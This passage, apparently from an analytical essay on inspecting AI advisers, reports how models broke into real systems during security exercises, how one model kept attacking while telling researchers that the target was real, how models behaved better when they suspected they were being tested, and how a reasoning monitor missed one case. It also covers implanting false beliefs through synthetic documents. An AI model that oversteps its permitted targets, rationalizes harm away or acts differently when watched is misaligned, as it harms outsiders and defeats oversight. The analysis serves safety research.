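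A third description puts the difference in the objective. The logarithm doesn't change how the options rank, so the adviser is also maximizing an ordinary expected utility in which the last of 10,000 deaths counts about 7.4 times as much as the first. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* proves that preferences of this sort are exactly the overlap between two families, one in which people fear that their probabilities are wrong and one in which they pass each utility through a curve before averaging.

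The line between planner and belief is partly a matter of description, because a programmer could write this adviser in either of the first two ways. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a procedure with separate steps for optimizing and forecasting. In the forecasting step, a decision maker who distrusts the model uses probabilities deliberately tilted toward bad outcomes. A program with a tilted forecasting step might display a 13% chance of attack, while one that used the exponential formula would display 2%. An inspector looking for skewed beliefs would object to the first program and pass the second, although both recommend the strike for the same reason.

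This is only partly true, because the inspector can change the stakes. The table below holds P at 2% and θ at 0.0002 and varies the number of people an attack would kill.

| Deaths if the rival attacks | Value of holding back | Tilted chance of attack (Q\*) | Chance that gives the same value without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 601 | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| 20,000 | 3,642 | 52.7% | 18.2% |

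If an adviser minimized expected deaths with a fixed belief, the last column would show the same percentage in every row. A rising percentage points to the planner's treatment of risk, or to an objective that counts deaths unequally. But varying the stakes can't show whether the adviser dislikes risk or fears that the 2% is wrong, because both lead to the same formula.

Financial economists face this problem with real data. As QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* explains, an investor who dislikes risk and has correct beliefs can produce bond prices identical to those produced by one who is indifferent to risk and has mistaken beliefs. In a 2015 study, Piazzesi and co-authors used surveys of professional forecasters to separate the two, and attributed part of the apparent risk aversion to beliefs. In a numerical illustration, QuantEcon splits a measured risk price of 3.0 into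 2.1 from mistaken beliefs and 0.9 from actual risk aversion. The inspector can similarly ask the adviser for its forecasts, but this helps only if the adviser reports the probabilities it actually uses.

### Planners inside trained networks

All of these settings would be easy to find in a hand-written program, but a network can also learn to plan during training, and then its settings are somewhere in the weights. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network with no explicit world model that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the network's internal state where it would next push a box from each square. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they improved when the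 network had extra time before its first move.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal state to mark the short route as one it would never use. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. They did not change the rules of the game or the reward used to train the network.

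*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes further, working out much of the planning procedure of a network of the same design from its weights. When two routes are equally good, slightly stronger weights for "down" than for "right" can break the tie. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the network's internal scores for routes don't depend on length. It generally prefers short routes because its search extends routes from both ends a few squares at a time, and the short ones connect first. This preference comes from how the search runs, so an inspector would not find it among the network's values. Multiplying one group of weights by 1.4 lengthened the network's plans, and it then solved a 40-by-40 level despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

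This is roughly what an inspector would want to know about a planner, but learning it took detailed work on a small network that plays one game, and 21 of the 96 channels in the network's internal state remained uninterpreted.

Planning is much harder to verify in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes what comes before it. They found this in simple cases. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters already represents "accountant", which leads it to write "an" rather than "a". But when models from the same family completed rhyming couplets, even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

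A model may also contain information that looks like a plan but has no effect on its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models writing couplets. In the largest models of three families, they could use probes to read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the end of the first line. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the other models almost never did. An inspector using only probes would have concluded that all three models planned in the same way.

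The inspector also cannot assume that a tool for reading facts will work on plans. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a group of methods that located factual recall in a model failed to locate planning in the same model. Some limits on planning may be easier to establish because they follow from the network's architecture. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, or 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight. This result covers only one construction, but it illustrates how an engineering decision, such as the number of layers, can set a planning horizon without anyone intending it to.

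### Parts of the planner outside the weights

A language-model agent is a model plus the software that runs it, and much of its planner can be in the software. The list of tools limits the agent's options. If the adviser has tools for drafting military orders and none for contacting the rival, it may never consider the hotline call. Other settings limit the number of steps and the length of the reasoning, and determine which of several draft answers becomes the recommendation.

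These settings can change play while the weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort, and at high effort it considered more moves and won more games. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes software that adds its own search. In Tree of Thoughts, a model writes several partial solutions, evaluates them and can go back to an earlier one. Later systems search over sequences of actions, and some consult a separate predictive model before acting, so part of the world model, like part of the search, can be outside the weights.

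Test scores may not show whether an agent's owner has chosen a design that plans one step at a time or one that writes a full plan and revises it only when necessary. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares the two designs on question-answering tasks that required tools, and neither was consistently more accurate. The paper adds that planning one step at a time may still be better in highly uncertain environments, and a military crisis is one.

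Reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to identify its planner either, because the reasoning can misrepresent how the agent chooses. Chen and colleagues found that models wrote out long sequences of moves and replies, but a rule that ignored everything after the first move predicted their choices better, for every model they fitted. When the researchers removed everything about the chosen move from three models' reasoning and let the models choose again, the choice changed in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced the figure to below 5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example in which a model miscounts the pieces and empty squares on a tic-tac-toe board but still makes the best possible move.

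An inspector who had verified every model weight would still need the agent's instructions, tools, limits and selection code. The inspector would also need some assurance that the same versions will run in a crisis, because an owner can edit a settings file in minutes.

### Good reasons for an unusual planner

If an inspector finds a short horizon or a strong aversion to risk, the owner might have an innocent explanation. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems in which good performance depended on about 100 future steps. Planners that had to estimate their world model from 5 to 50 short records of experience usually did better with a much shorter horizon, on average about three steps or fewer. A planner with a long horizon can choose a policy that looks good only because its model is wrong. The best horizon grew longer as the planner had more data. Since there is little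 data on wars between powers with AI advisers, an owner could reasonably limit how far its system looks ahead.

A short horizon does not by itself make a planner safe, as the one-week search showed. With an accurate model, looking less far ahead usually reduces the value a planner achieves. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, relates the size of that loss to features of the rewards and transitions. An inspector could ask the owner whether it had examined those features for the crisis.

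Missing options can have innocent explanations too. A government might keep the hotline off the adviser's list because only its diplomats may decide to call. Risk aversion is also a sensible response to a doubtful model. QuantEcon compares it to that of a good econometrician, who knows that many other models fit the data nearly as well and wants a decision that is good enough under all of them. An unusual planner is therefore not evidence of bad faith, though it may still be dangerous to the rival.

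In the crisis, this kind of caution favored a strike only because the world model treated the strike's 500 deaths as certain. If the model includes a 30% chance of retaliation, with θ and the 2% chance of attack unchanged, the value of striking rises to about 5,850 while the value of holding back stays at 601, so the adviser holds back. An owner who defends the planner as cautious should be able to show that the adviser also treats the consequences of its own strike as uncertain.

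## Language models: written goals, implanted beliefs and actual conduct

The crisis adviser's owner could declare its whole objective in one sentence, but companies that build language models publish a longer, looser document, usually called a constitution or model specification. It describes in ordinary prose how a model should behave, and the company uses it in training. This document is the closest thing current systems have to a declared objective, and researchers can compare it with what the models do.

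### Specifications and their gaps

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 queries that set one principle against another. They compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and found significant disagreement in more than 70,000 cases. Some disagreement is expected because companies want different things from their models, but the researchers also found thousands of cases where the principles in a specification directly contradict each other or allow more than one interpretation.

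A utility function cannot contradict itself in this way, because it gives each outcome one number. A list of principles usually doesn't specify how to weigh one against another. Suppose the adviser's specification requires it to minimize deaths and also to put its own country's citizens first, and that an attack would kill only those citizens and a first strike only the rival's. At a 3% chance of attack, holding back leads to 300 expected deaths and a strike to 500. An adviser that uses the second principle only to break ties recommends holding back. An adviser that takes "first" to mean double weight counts the 300 deaths as 600 and recommends the strike. Both readings fit the text, so an inspector who had verified every word of it could not call either recommendation a violation.

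One could instead try to infer a model's real priorities from its answers. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* does this with 43,960 of the stress-test questions, ranking each model's values by how strongly its answers express them. The rankings sometimes predict what the model does on new questions where safety isn't at stake, but not consistently.

A specification also omits the model's particular task. The business that deploys the model adds its own instructions, and a user then sets the task. An inspector who read even a perfectly consistent specification would learn how the model should do its work, but not what work it had been given or what it would believe while doing it.

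### Implanting a false belief

An owner can change what a language model treats as true without changing its specification. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deep such a change can go. They wrote 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility and implanted them, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Relation to what the model had learned |
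|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts some records, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but conflicts with science on inspection |
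| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Conflicts with elementary physics |

The researchers compared three methods. Prompting puts the claim in the instructions the model reads before each conversation, and they used the most persuasive of 20 versions. Mechanistic editing changes specific weights so that the model links a subject to a new fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from an imagined world where the claim is true.

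The tests of *generality* checked whether a model used a false claim in related tasks without being asked about it directly, since a model that had only learned to repeat the claim would not do this. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate roughly what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Prompted models and document-trained models both applied the false temperature in such tasks. A belief about gravity changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others.

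Prompted and document-trained models differed on the tests of *robustness*. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. It mostly survived in document-trained models, many of which argued back with supporting details from the imagined world. Models instructed only to pretend the claim was true answered simple questions well but did poorly when they had to scrutinize their answers, which is some evidence that the document-trained models were doing more than pretending.

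Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the false beliefs in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and tried four ways of encouraging it to think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). None of the four consistently weakened the beliefs. When the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely reversed it.

Implanted beliefs in egregiously false claims were brittle. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could pick out the error when researchers asked it to criticize a text that asserted the same law. The model's apparent belief therefore depended on the task.

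The third set of tests examined the model's internal representations. Ordinary probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones, generally classified implanted claims as true, except for the most egregious. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained stricter probes to distinguish the false ones. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the probes seem to have relied partly on quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

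The false answer's plausibility, measured as the probability the original model gave it, accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The results for the newest events are less impressive than they look because the original model often favored the false version already. The tests also used another language model as judge and dropped ambiguous answers.

The beliefs that matter to the crisis adviser are plausible, since no law of nature rules out an 8% chance of attack or a past attack by the rival on a neighbor that had just stood down. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not forecasts of war, but their rough-estimate tests show that an implanted fact can change a numerical estimate several reasoning steps away. They also found that the effect grew with model size and that the documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate. An inspector should not expect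 a cheap model or a small budget to rule out implanted beliefs.

This kind of training can leave a visible trace. Some models brought up the implanted subject in conversations only distantly related to it, and some could name the claim when asked what falsehood they had recently learned. But the researchers removed most of this trace without weakening the belief much. A prompted belief is easier to find because an inspector can read it in the instructions.

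### When a belief about the model works like a goal

Wang and colleagues had already used the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), where they tested whether such beliefs withstand scrutiny and how models represent them. Slocum's team extended the tests to practical tasks and indirect consequences.

Another finding from Anthropic, published in January 2025, is harder to fit into the three-part picture. The researchers trained a model on documents that discussed *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training by means the designers did not intend. The documents did not demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them changed how much the model did it. They only described how AI systems of its kind behave, and contained no new reward function or instructions.

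In decision theory, a report about how similar agents behave is evidence, so it bears on an agent's beliefs rather than its goals. A language model, however, is first trained to predict text, and text about an AI system's habits can change its prediction of what that system will do next. When the model is that system, the prediction is also its conduct. An inspector who listed the model's goals and beliefs separately would miss part of such a document's effect by putting it on either list. The document could change the model's behavior while the owner truthfully said that the specification had not changed.

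### Exercises that reached real systems

Two sets of incidents in 2026 allow a more direct comparison of belief and objective. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but this was unintentionally false because a configuration error had left the connection open.

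Such cases were rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others that were similarly severe. The models were also running without the safeguards included in released versions, and they had been told to attack something.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed the internet around them was a simulation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed three of the incidents in July, had based that explanation on the models' reasoning, where they regularly wrote that the internet was simulated. The explanation implied that the objective was harmless and the world model was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they said they believed.

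Anthropic changed its mind after reading the models' reasoning more closely, examining their internal activity and running *resampling* experiments. In these, researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, edited what it had just read, and counted how often it took the same action. Because the weights and the task stay fixed while the evidence varies, resampling can separate influences that can't be distinguished from a record of behavior alone. Anthropic is less certain of the resampling results than of what it learned from the models' reasoning and their answers to questions, because resampling is sensitive to how it is set up.

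| Model | How it described the target | Edit with little or no effect on conduct | Edit that changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Record of a business several years old: engagement with the target went from 69% to 67% | Notice that access was not permitted: 23%. Operator's note forbidding it: 0% |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | None reported | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real: standing down rose from 5.5% to 100% |
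| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs of a real system: out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45% | Explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet: 0% by the original route |

Opus 4.7's conduct depended on its belief about permission. It correctly described its target as a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The prompt had not listed which systems were in bounds. An inspector who tested only whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have found that its belief was accurate and predicted its conduct incorrectly.

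That belief was also shallow. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that its authorization did not cover a real company's system. The document-trained models, by contrast, had defended false claims through four turns of argument. Opus 4.7 had still acted on its belief for a long stretch of the exercise, and in reruns it raised the question of ownership or authorization unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

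Belief seems to have mattered for the internal research model too. It stood down in 5.5% of runs, but in none when the company's name was changed to an invented one. However, the model had weighed the evidence unevenly. During the exercise, it judged only 31% of its observations to be signs of the real internet, while a separate copy shown each observation alone judged 66% of them that way.

The available options also affected behavior. The research model's assigned target had shut down, so it could not finish its task. When the researchers reran that moment with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command it used did not work. The lack of one harmless option shaped what these models did, as with the missing hotline call, and reading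 their goals would not have revealed this.

### Beliefs that follow the plan

Mythos 5 fits the three-part picture worst. Copies of the model that were shown the evidence piece by piece attributed 79% of the pieces to real systems, but the model in the incident clearly did so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also stopped the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of the answers were yes. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the model carried out the harmful step.

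Under the expected-utility rule, a choice follows from beliefs, but here the stated belief changed to suit a choice already made. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and continued. Across similar exchanges, it retreated from its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in 7%. It also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% against 13%) when told that the people running the exercise would not read the answer.

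Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 point to an agent and harming an outsider is worth −10. If r is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is 1 − 10r, so the agent should stop when r passes 10%. Now suppose it writes that the target may well be real but goes ahead anyway. The cause could be its objective, if it gives outsiders much less weight than 10; its beliefs, if it acts on a lower probability than the one it writes; or its planner, if it stops using either number once it has chosen a course. A transcript of its actions is consistent with all three.

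One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the planner at least partly explains the model's behavior. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in view, 55% when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. The reminder was the same each time, and the extra turns gave the model no reason to care less about outsiders or to believe it had wider permission. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

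A hidden belief remains possible, because readings of the model's internal state weakly suggested doubts that it never wrote down. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, though it reports that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Its current explanation is that models interpret evidence in ways that favor continuing and are too willing to risk harm for the sake of the task.

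### Telling the model that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project run by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

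Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute still did not know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". The institute's full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), studied this question by editing the model's memory. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the worst step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool responses, or asked it about the situation.

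After about four edits, Mythos 5 told the researchers more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Its conduct did not change, and with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every sample.

An instruction had much more effect than the information. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the 16 edits, the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples. If behavior followed simply from beliefs and objectives, an agent trying not to harm real people should not need the order once it accepted that the person was real. Mythos 5 behaved more as if its limits came from commands than from concern for people and the facts in front of it. Three failures in 25 is still a high rate for an explicit prohibition, although operators would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, not in a summary.

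Anthropic's edited transcripts seem to conflict with this, because a single explicit statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed the statement in output the model had just read, before it had committed to the plan. AISI placed its information in a summary of an almost complete plan, then gave the model up to 50 more turns. If reminders lose half their effect within three turns, a fact in an old summary might well lose more. Neither group tested this explanation across both settings. Even in Anthropic's experiment, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs, so the statement changed its method more reliably than its goal.

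Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in AISI's comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. The document-trained model showed a similar gap when it calculated with a false law of gravity that it could also identify as false. Interviewing a system tests how it answers questions, which may be a different skill from the one it uses twenty hours into a task.

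Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, a model would infer that a maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments most, and more than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but describe their evidence for this as indirect. If they are right, the model could be described as having learned either an objective different from its published one or a planner that neglects the published one. We cannot tell from the record alone which description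 is correct, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

A convenient false belief can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

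### What restraint reveals about aims

AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common such conduct was. Mythos 5 attempted the final step against an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models each did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two never did.

These rates are poor measures of the models' aims. GPT-5.5 never attempted the last step, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 5 and several others mostly wrote that the action would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's low rate could therefore rise if the obstacles disappeared, even with the same model and declared objective.

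GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Acting against an outsider who does not exist may be weak evidence of how a model would treat a real one. The action still broke the limits of the exercise, and AISI recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Such a statement can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

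Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in these exercises, and better training may be the reason. But they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from this suspicion. A model that keeps within bounds because it cares about outsiders will produce the same test results as one that does so because it thinks someone is checking. Whenever the second model recognizes a test, it believes it is being checked and so restrains itself.

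## Recovering a world model from behavior under assigned goals

Interviews poorly predicted what Mythos 5 would do, and its behavior on one task was consistent with several explanations. An inspector could instead give a system many goals and infer its beliefs from how its choices change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. The method uses only the agent's choices, so an owner could allow it without handing over the system's weights.

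They describe the result as completing a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Learning a world model takes several goals, just as learning a reward function can take several environments. A verified declared objective provides only one goal, so the inspector must set it aside during the test and assign others.

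### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose the inspector wants to know the chance of an attack if the adviser's side holds back in a crisis. The method sets a goal that covers the next N such crises and requires the adviser's side to hold back in all of them. The adviser meets the goal if it presses button A now and then sees at most k attacks, or if it presses button B now and then sees more than k. (In the paper, the buttons are two different first actions.) Because holding back is compulsory, nothing the adviser does later changes the number of attacks, so its best choice is the button that matches the more likely result. The algorithm uses only this first choice, so nobody has to wait for N crises.

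If each crisis has the same chance p of an attack, the number of attacks X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = [N! / (r! (N − r)!)] pʳ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

The inspector repeats the question with different values of k to find the smallest k at which the adviser presses A. With 25 crises, an adviser that always picks the likelier result would behave as follows.

| Chance of attack | No attacks | At most 1 | At most 2 | Smallest k at which it presses A | Estimate (k/25) |
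|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 91% | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 28% | 64% | 87% | 1 | 4% |
| 8% | 12% | 39% | 68% | 2 | 8% |

The switch comes at the median number of attacks, which is always within one of N × p, so dividing the median by N gives an estimate of p. An inspector who halves the range each time needs at most five questions to find the switch. Unlike the earlier questions about first strikes, these use goals based on the number of attacks, so the estimate doesn't depend on how many deaths the adviser expects.

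### Depth, failure rate and error

Real agents sometimes press the wrong button, so the theorem allows for a *failure rate* δ. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals the agent must complete in order. Each crisis adds two sub-goals (holding back, then getting the specified outcome) and the button adds one, so a goal with N crises has depth 2N + 1.

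For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the proof, let k\* be the value at which the agent's choice switches. "k\* attacks or fewer" and "k\* attacks or more" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), because otherwise the agent would fail too often. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a result t or more standard deviations to one side of the mean has a probability of at most 1/(1 + t²). So k\* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean, N × P. Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

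Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. For the best-trained agents, deeper goals reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities from 0.066 to 0.031. For the least trained, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because querying cannot recover knowledge an agent lacks. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate. These agents were an easy case because their designers built them to plan with an explicit world model. Even the lowest average error, about three percentage points, is as large as the difference between a 2% and a 5% probability.

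The method fails for an agent that pursues only goals for its next step. To pursue them perfectly, the agent needs to know which action makes each result most likely, but not how likely. An adviser that always picks the action less likely to bring an attack this week might put the two chances at 1% and 2%, or at 80% and 90%. A second theorem shows that such an agent's choices put no limit on any single probability. Systems that plan very little therefore reveal the least about their world models, even though their declared objectives are the most informative. The theorem assumes that the observer knows none of the probabilities, but a choice between betting on an attack and betting on a die would supply a known one.

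### One transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues object in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that no imperfect agent can stay within a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth. If an agent that responds only to its current state and goal falls 1% short of the best possible performance on some task, it will fall more than 10% short on a goal that requires it to succeed at that task 11 times in a row, since 0.99¹¹ is about 0.895. They therefore require competence only on goals that test a single transition.

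Their questions compare exactly r attacks with exactly r + 1. A perfect agent changes its choice when p passes (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the questions divide the range from 0 to 1 into N + 1 equal steps. For an imperfect agent with δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks as 1/N, whereas the earlier bound shrinks only as 1/√N. The second term doesn't shrink. At δ = 0.1 and P = 2%, the second term is a quarter of a percentage point, so the earlier bound becomes tighter after about 3,000 crises.

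This guarantee covers only transitions that pass a filter, which checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. Whoever runs the filter must know that probability or have a reliable estimate of it. A simulator can supply the probability, but in a crisis between two particular countries, the probability is itself in dispute.

In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Lu and colleagues found that most transitions failed certification. At δ = 0.1, 46% were certified with 25 trials and 25% with 400. At δ = 0.01, 26% were certified with 25 trials and 3% with 400. In a larger maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both depended on certified transitions, but often went in circles when the task depended on uncertified ones. The main tests of the error bound used only transitions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, so they did not cover probabilities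 as small as 2%.

### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually choose with some randomness, and no adviser sees everything its rival does. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomizes, the inspector looks for the point where A becomes the more frequent choice. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could toss a coin at every question and reveal nothing. The error bound is looser:

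√[ 2P(1 − P)L / N ] + (2L/3 + 1) / N, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

The result also holds when the agent cannot see the true state, as long as the goals are about what really happens. If they are about what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know anything about the world. For example, an adviser that received the same report every week could perfectly achieve goals about reports while knowing nothing about attacks. The inspector would have to ask about actual attacks and trust that the adviser's variable for "attack" means what the inspector means by the word.

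Cifuentes also proves that simpler questions can work, with an error of order log n/n for agents that don't randomize. For example, the adviser could be asked to choose between "an attack in the next crisis" and "no attack in the next 100 crises", a question a diplomat could understand. If the chance of attack in each crisis is 2%, these outcomes have probabilities of 2% and 13%. If it is 5%, the probabilities are 5% and 0.6%, so the adviser's answer distinguishes the two cases.

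### Telling 2% from 5%

Suppose the true chance of attack is 2% and δ is 0.1. To keep the estimate on the correct side of the original adviser's 5% threshold, the error must stay within three percentage points. By the first bound,

n − 1 ≥ (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.03²) ≈ 48.4,

so the goals must be about 50 deep, which means 25 crises. For a certified transition, the second bound needs 22 crises. That saves little, because a goal with 22 crises is still 45 deep.

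However, the bounds depend on the true chance, which the inspector does not know. An inspector who estimates 2% and wants to rule out 5% has to use the error bound for a true chance of 5%, which requires longer runs.

| Bound | Crises needed if the true chance is 2% | Crises needed to rule out 5% after an estimate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Competent at all goals, no randomness | 25 (depth 51) | 59 (depth 119) |
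| Certified transition, no randomness | 22 (depth 45) | 25 (depth 51) |
| Competent at all goals, may randomize | 116 (depth 233) | 174 (depth 349) |

These bounds cover every possible probability, so they are pessimistic for an inspector who cares about one threshold. A single question about 15 crises would do for an agent that doesn't randomize. If the adviser picks "no attacks" over "at least one", then

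(1 − p)¹⁵ ≥ 0.9 × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁵],

and solving for p shows that it is at most 4.9%. If p is 2%, the two results have probabilities of 74% and 26%, so an adviser with δ = 0.1 has to pick "no attacks".

The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate accurately because the possible error shrinks more slowly than P does. The next table uses the first bound, again with δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Largest error with 25 trials | Error relative to the truth | Trials needed to be within half of the truth |
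|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 points | 21% | 5 |
| 2% | 3.0 points | 148% | 218 |
| 0.1% | 0.67 points | 666% | 4,440 |

For a war that would kill a million people, an error of 0.67 percentage points amounts to about 6,700 expected deaths, far more than the 500 from a first strike. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one that plans only a limited number of steps ahead, need not have learned such transitions at all. Someone inspecting a crisis adviser most wants to know about these same transitions.

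### True probabilities and the adviser's own

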